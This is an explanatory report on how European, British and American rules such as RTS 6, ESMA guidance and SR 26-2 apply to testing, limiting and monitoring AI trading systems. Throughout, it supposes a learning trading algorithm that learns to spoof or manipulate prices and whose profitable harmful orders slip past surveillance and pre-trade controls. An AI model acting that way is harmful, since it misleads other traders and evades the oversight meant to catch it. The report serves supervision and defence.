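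In the annual stress tests, the firm must run its systems with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest trading volume, of the previous six months. If the dealer's busiest period produced 40 million messages, it would test with 80 million. These tests show whether the firm's computers can cope, but not whether the learner would withdraw its offers during a market panic. The general duty to test behaviour in stressed markets covers that question but doesn't specify a scenario.

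Finally, before release, the dealer must set limits on the number of instruments and venues, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. It might start with five bonds on one venue. This caps the damage from an early mistake, but good behaviour under tight limits is weak evidence of how the system will behave when they are loosened. A learning algorithm whose orders barely move the price has little impact to exploit, and may learn to manipulate prices only after the dealer lets it trade more.

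### Watching it trade

Once the learner is live, the dealer's duties run on different clocks.

| Timing | Duty under RTS 6 |
|---|---|
| Before each order | Block orders that break limits on price, value or size, and cap the number of messages |
| Within five seconds | Alert staff to unexpected trading by an algorithm |
| By the end of the next trading day | Produce alerts about possible market manipulation |
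| Every year | Run the stress tests, review the surveillance system and assess compliance |

Five seconds is a quick response for a person, but Knight's router made an average of more than 7,000 unwanted trades in that time. Limits that act before each order therefore matter more when a program runs out of control. RTS 6 also requires a throttle that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

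The trader in charge of the learner must watch it in real time, and so must an independent risk function. ESMA says the head of the trading desk does not count as independent. The firm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately and identify the algorithm behind each one. It must also be able to shut a program down without creating disorderly trading conditions, which is difficult for a market maker because switching off the learner removes offers from a market that may already be short of them.

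ESMA also considers it good practice, where feasible, for a firm to measure how its own orders affect the market during the day and adjust its limits accordingly. This could catch the learning algorithm in the FMSB's example, which mistakes its own price impact for a market signal and trades faster and faster. A limit on the size of each order would not catch this if every order were of ordinary size.

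Surveillance is the duty that best fits learning systems, because it monitors orders rather than the logic behind them. The surveillance system must cover every order the firm sends, including its clients' orders, and be able to replay the data. Each year, the firm must check that the system still suits its trading and keeps both false alerts and missed cases low. However, if a trading system learned to spoof during weekend retraining, it could do so all Monday before an alert arrived on Tuesday.

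RTS 6 also requires a firm to compare its own trading logs with its venues' and brokers' records, in real time if they supply the information in real time. This comparison would have revealed the missing shares in the invented Nvidia trade. But no broker has a record that can be used to check an LLM agent's stored belief that Nvidia's outlook is positive. The *AI Agent Observability in Finance* survey describes this as a weakness in existing rules, which treat a system's state as whatever the firm's books show.

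### When retraining makes a new program

RTS 6 requires firms to test again before a "substantial update". For each material change to the software, they must also record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The regulation doesn't define "substantial update" or "material change".

ESMA treats them as the same thing, namely any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists changes that should make a firm consider retesting, including new decision rules, new markets, new data feeds and "retraining or modifying machine learning components". So the bond dealer may be making a material change every weekend. ESMA does not require a full retest every time, because the list describes good practice and the briefing is not binding.

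ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up. Suppose each weekend's retraining makes the learner's average order 2% larger, and the dealer retests only after a change of more than 5%. If the dealer compares each version with the previous week's, it will never retest, even though orders will be 2.8 times as large after a year. If it compares each version with the last one it fully tested, it will retest after the third weekend. The second method is better and takes almost no extra work.

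Changes to a trained model are harder to record. An engineer who edits code can note that the counter has moved to another part of the program. Retraining changes thousands or millions of numbers, and an approver would learn nothing from a list of them. A useful entry would identify the training data and settings, and show how the new version's orders differ from the old one's in a fixed set of situations.

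A learner that updates itself after every trade is even harder to fit under the rule, because no one has a chance to approve each new version. The dealer could let the learner train on live data in the background and release a frozen copy each week. The trading system would adapt more slowly, but each copy could go through the tests.

When a firm rents a language model, the vendor may be the one that changes it. ESMA holds the trading firm fully responsible for algorithms it buys or outsources. The contract should give the firm access to data and testing documents, and the firm must be able to suspend trading without the vendor's consent. Suspending trading is easier than noticing that the model has changed, because the firm controls the connection to the market. To detect a change, the firm could give the agent the same test cases every morning and check whether the answers differ.

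Firms that use high-frequency techniques must also keep a record of every order for five years. Each record includes the time, price, quantity and a code for the person or algorithm that made the decision to trade, but not the algorithm's input data or the reason for the decision. An investigator could work out which version was running by matching the order's time to the firm's log of changes, provided the firm had logged every retraining.

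The AFM says the regulation requires firms to be able to reconstruct trading decisions afterwards, though the text on surveillance requires only that they can replay order and transaction data. A replay would show that the bond learner cancelled a large bid after selling, but not what state of the market had led it to place the bid.

### Explaining the model or monitoring its outputs

RTS 6 contains little about explanation. It requires compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the firm's algorithms work and to stay in contact with people who know the details. ESMA concludes from this that algorithms should be explainable, and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions.

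One phrase is weak support for all of that, and a general understanding may not help much with detection. Anyone at the bond dealer could learn in an afternoon to explain correctly how a reinforcement learner works, what data it receives and what its reward is, and still not know that it had learned to spoof.

The FMSB argues that the risk of an AI system comes from the scope and complexity of its task rather than from the technique. A neural network that forecasts trading volume for an otherwise ordinary program has a narrow task, and the program's limits contain its errors. A bot that imitates a trader's judgement has a much broader task, even if it trades less often. The FMSB expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained, so it wants firms to concentrate on monitoring outputs and on controls outside the model.

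The accidents with simple programs support the first half of this argument. The mutual fund's selling rule in 2010 used no advanced technique, but its task was to sell $4.1 billion of futures regardless of price. Still, technique matters more than the FMSB acknowledges. In the experiment by Anand and colleagues, Q-learners and language models had the same task, but only the Q-learners withdrew from a healthy fund. A supervisor who classified the two systems by task alone would have expected them to behave alike.

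A firm can't check an order against a right answer, as it can a forecast. It can search its orders for known patterns such as spoofing, but tacit collusion is harder to search for. The FMSB also says that validation should at least establish that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions. Khatchadourian's replays showed that LLM agents often fail that test.

One of the FMSB's examples shows that monitoring outputs is not always enough. A firm uses AI to search its notes, emails and call records about a client, and the system recommends a worse price because the client has been trading less. If the client complains, monitoring can show that similar clients received better prices, but not whether the reason was fair. The FMSB admits that such decisions may be hard to explain, and that it would be difficult to decide how to test a highly autonomous learning system and whether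 its controls are reasonable.

The FMSB's argument is stronger when it comes to finding harm, because a reviewer can examine every order but can ask for an explanation only after something looks wrong. Explanation becomes more useful at that point, since a dealer who knows only that the learner spoofs has little choice but to switch it off. If the dealer also knows that it spoofs because its penalty for large positions is too low, they can change the penalty.

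The annual self-assessment could bring both kinds of evidence together. The firm's risk managers write it, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. ESMA wants firms to go through RTS 6 article by article, give a reason for each claim of compliance, and show supervisors how they have taken their use of AI into account. Such an assessment would contain much more than the certificate Knight's chief executive signed. But the firm is still assessing itself, and it will look hardest for the problems it already knows about.

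### The AFM's proposals

In an April 2026 study, the AFM proposed adding to these duties. Supervisors would define standards of accountability before firms deploy trading agents at scale. Every agent that can place, change, route or cancel an order would have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company answerable for it. Any agents it created would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm couldn't escape the rules by letting one program launch another.

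Agents might also start trading directly with one another, away from exchanges. The AFM asks whether this could count as a trading venue, which would need authorisation under MiFID II.

Its most useful proposal for detection is to have firms document model versions, retraining history, changes to the model's objective and human interventions. Firms would also have to show that safeguards against abuse still work after deployment and after each retraining, because later training can weaken them. The bond dealer would then have to repeat its spoofing tests on each new version instead of relying on the result from the first release.

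The AFM also wants firms to test whether their models would behave like other firms' models under stress. A firm can do this only roughly, because it doesn't have its rivals' models. It could run its model against copies of itself to represent the worst case, in which every firm uses the same system. A supervisor with models from several firms could run a more realistic test.

The AFM presents these as priorities for debate, so none is binding yet. The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap because, according to ESMA, it does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is open to review every year. Trading systems that interact directly with people may have to meet transparency requirements, but the bond learner interacts only with the market.

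### Britain and the United States

Britain kept a UK version of RTS 6 in law when it left the EU, as the FCA's handbook entry *MiFID RTS 6* confirms. The bond dealer would therefore face similar duties in London and Amsterdam. If it were a bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for managing model risk would also apply to it. According to the FMSB, these principles cover AI as they do any other model.

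American rules treat orders and models separately. The market access rule requires brokers to block erroneous and excessive orders, whatever produced them. Guidance for banks covers the models themselves. From 2011, the main document was SR 11-7, which relied on staff independent of a model's developers to examine its design, monitor it and compare its outputs with actual outcomes.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps much of the earlier approach but applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the guidance still covers other AI models. Under the footnote, banks should use their general risk management to decide how to control the excluded systems.

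An LLM trading agent is clearly outside the new guidance. The bond dealer's reinforcement learner generates no text, but it decides and acts by itself. Because the footnote does not define "agentic", a bank could reasonably argue either that the guidance covers the learner or that it doesn't.

The exclusion also weakens one of the FMSB's arguments. In February it saw no clear need for a separate AI framework, partly because SR 11-7 and its British counterpart applied to every technique. Two months later, the American guidance no longer covered the newest systems.

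The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks using generative or agentic AI must still meet regulators' general expectations on risk management. It also reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use such systems. On 9 July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

SR 26-2 offers weak protection against market harm, even from the models it covers. The Federal Reserve says the guidance sets no enforceable standards and banks will not face criticism simply for departing from it, though supervisors can act on unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and its examples are losses, reporting errors and bad decisions at the bank. A learning model that earned steady profits by misleading other traders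 might therefore appear to be performing well until someone investigated it.

### What inspections and penalties have found

In 2024 ESMA and national regulators examined the controls that firms apply before sending orders, in the broadest published check of the European duties. It followed the Nordic flash crash of 2022, which a mistaken Citigroup order set off. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices often differed and were "not always robust".

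ESMA's new guidance addresses several of the failures in the earlier accidents. Under it, a block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block, and traders must not be able to avoid a hard block by splitting the order. For softer warnings, which Citigroup's trader could dismiss without scrolling through them, ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate action, such as entering the order's details again.

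Firms must also apply their limits to both the whole order and its parts, and keep a running total of the parts, to stop a program stuck in a loop. Knight's router lacked that check in 2012. ESMA published its version more than 13 years later, which suggests that supervisors could not assume firms had even this simple control.

These findings, like the penalties against Knight and Citigroup, concern orders that the firm did not want. They show that inspectors can find missing limits and slow alarms, usually after an expensive mistake has led them to the problem. They are not evidence that surveillance under RTS 6 would catch a learning system whose harmful orders made money.

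ESMA now expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls block or flag an order, and to use those counts when they revise their limits. A control that never triggers may be set too loosely. But the bond dealer's count would stay at zero if its learning algorithm spoofed with orders of ordinary size, so the dealer would need to add known examples of spoofing to its test data and check whether its surveillance system raised an alert.
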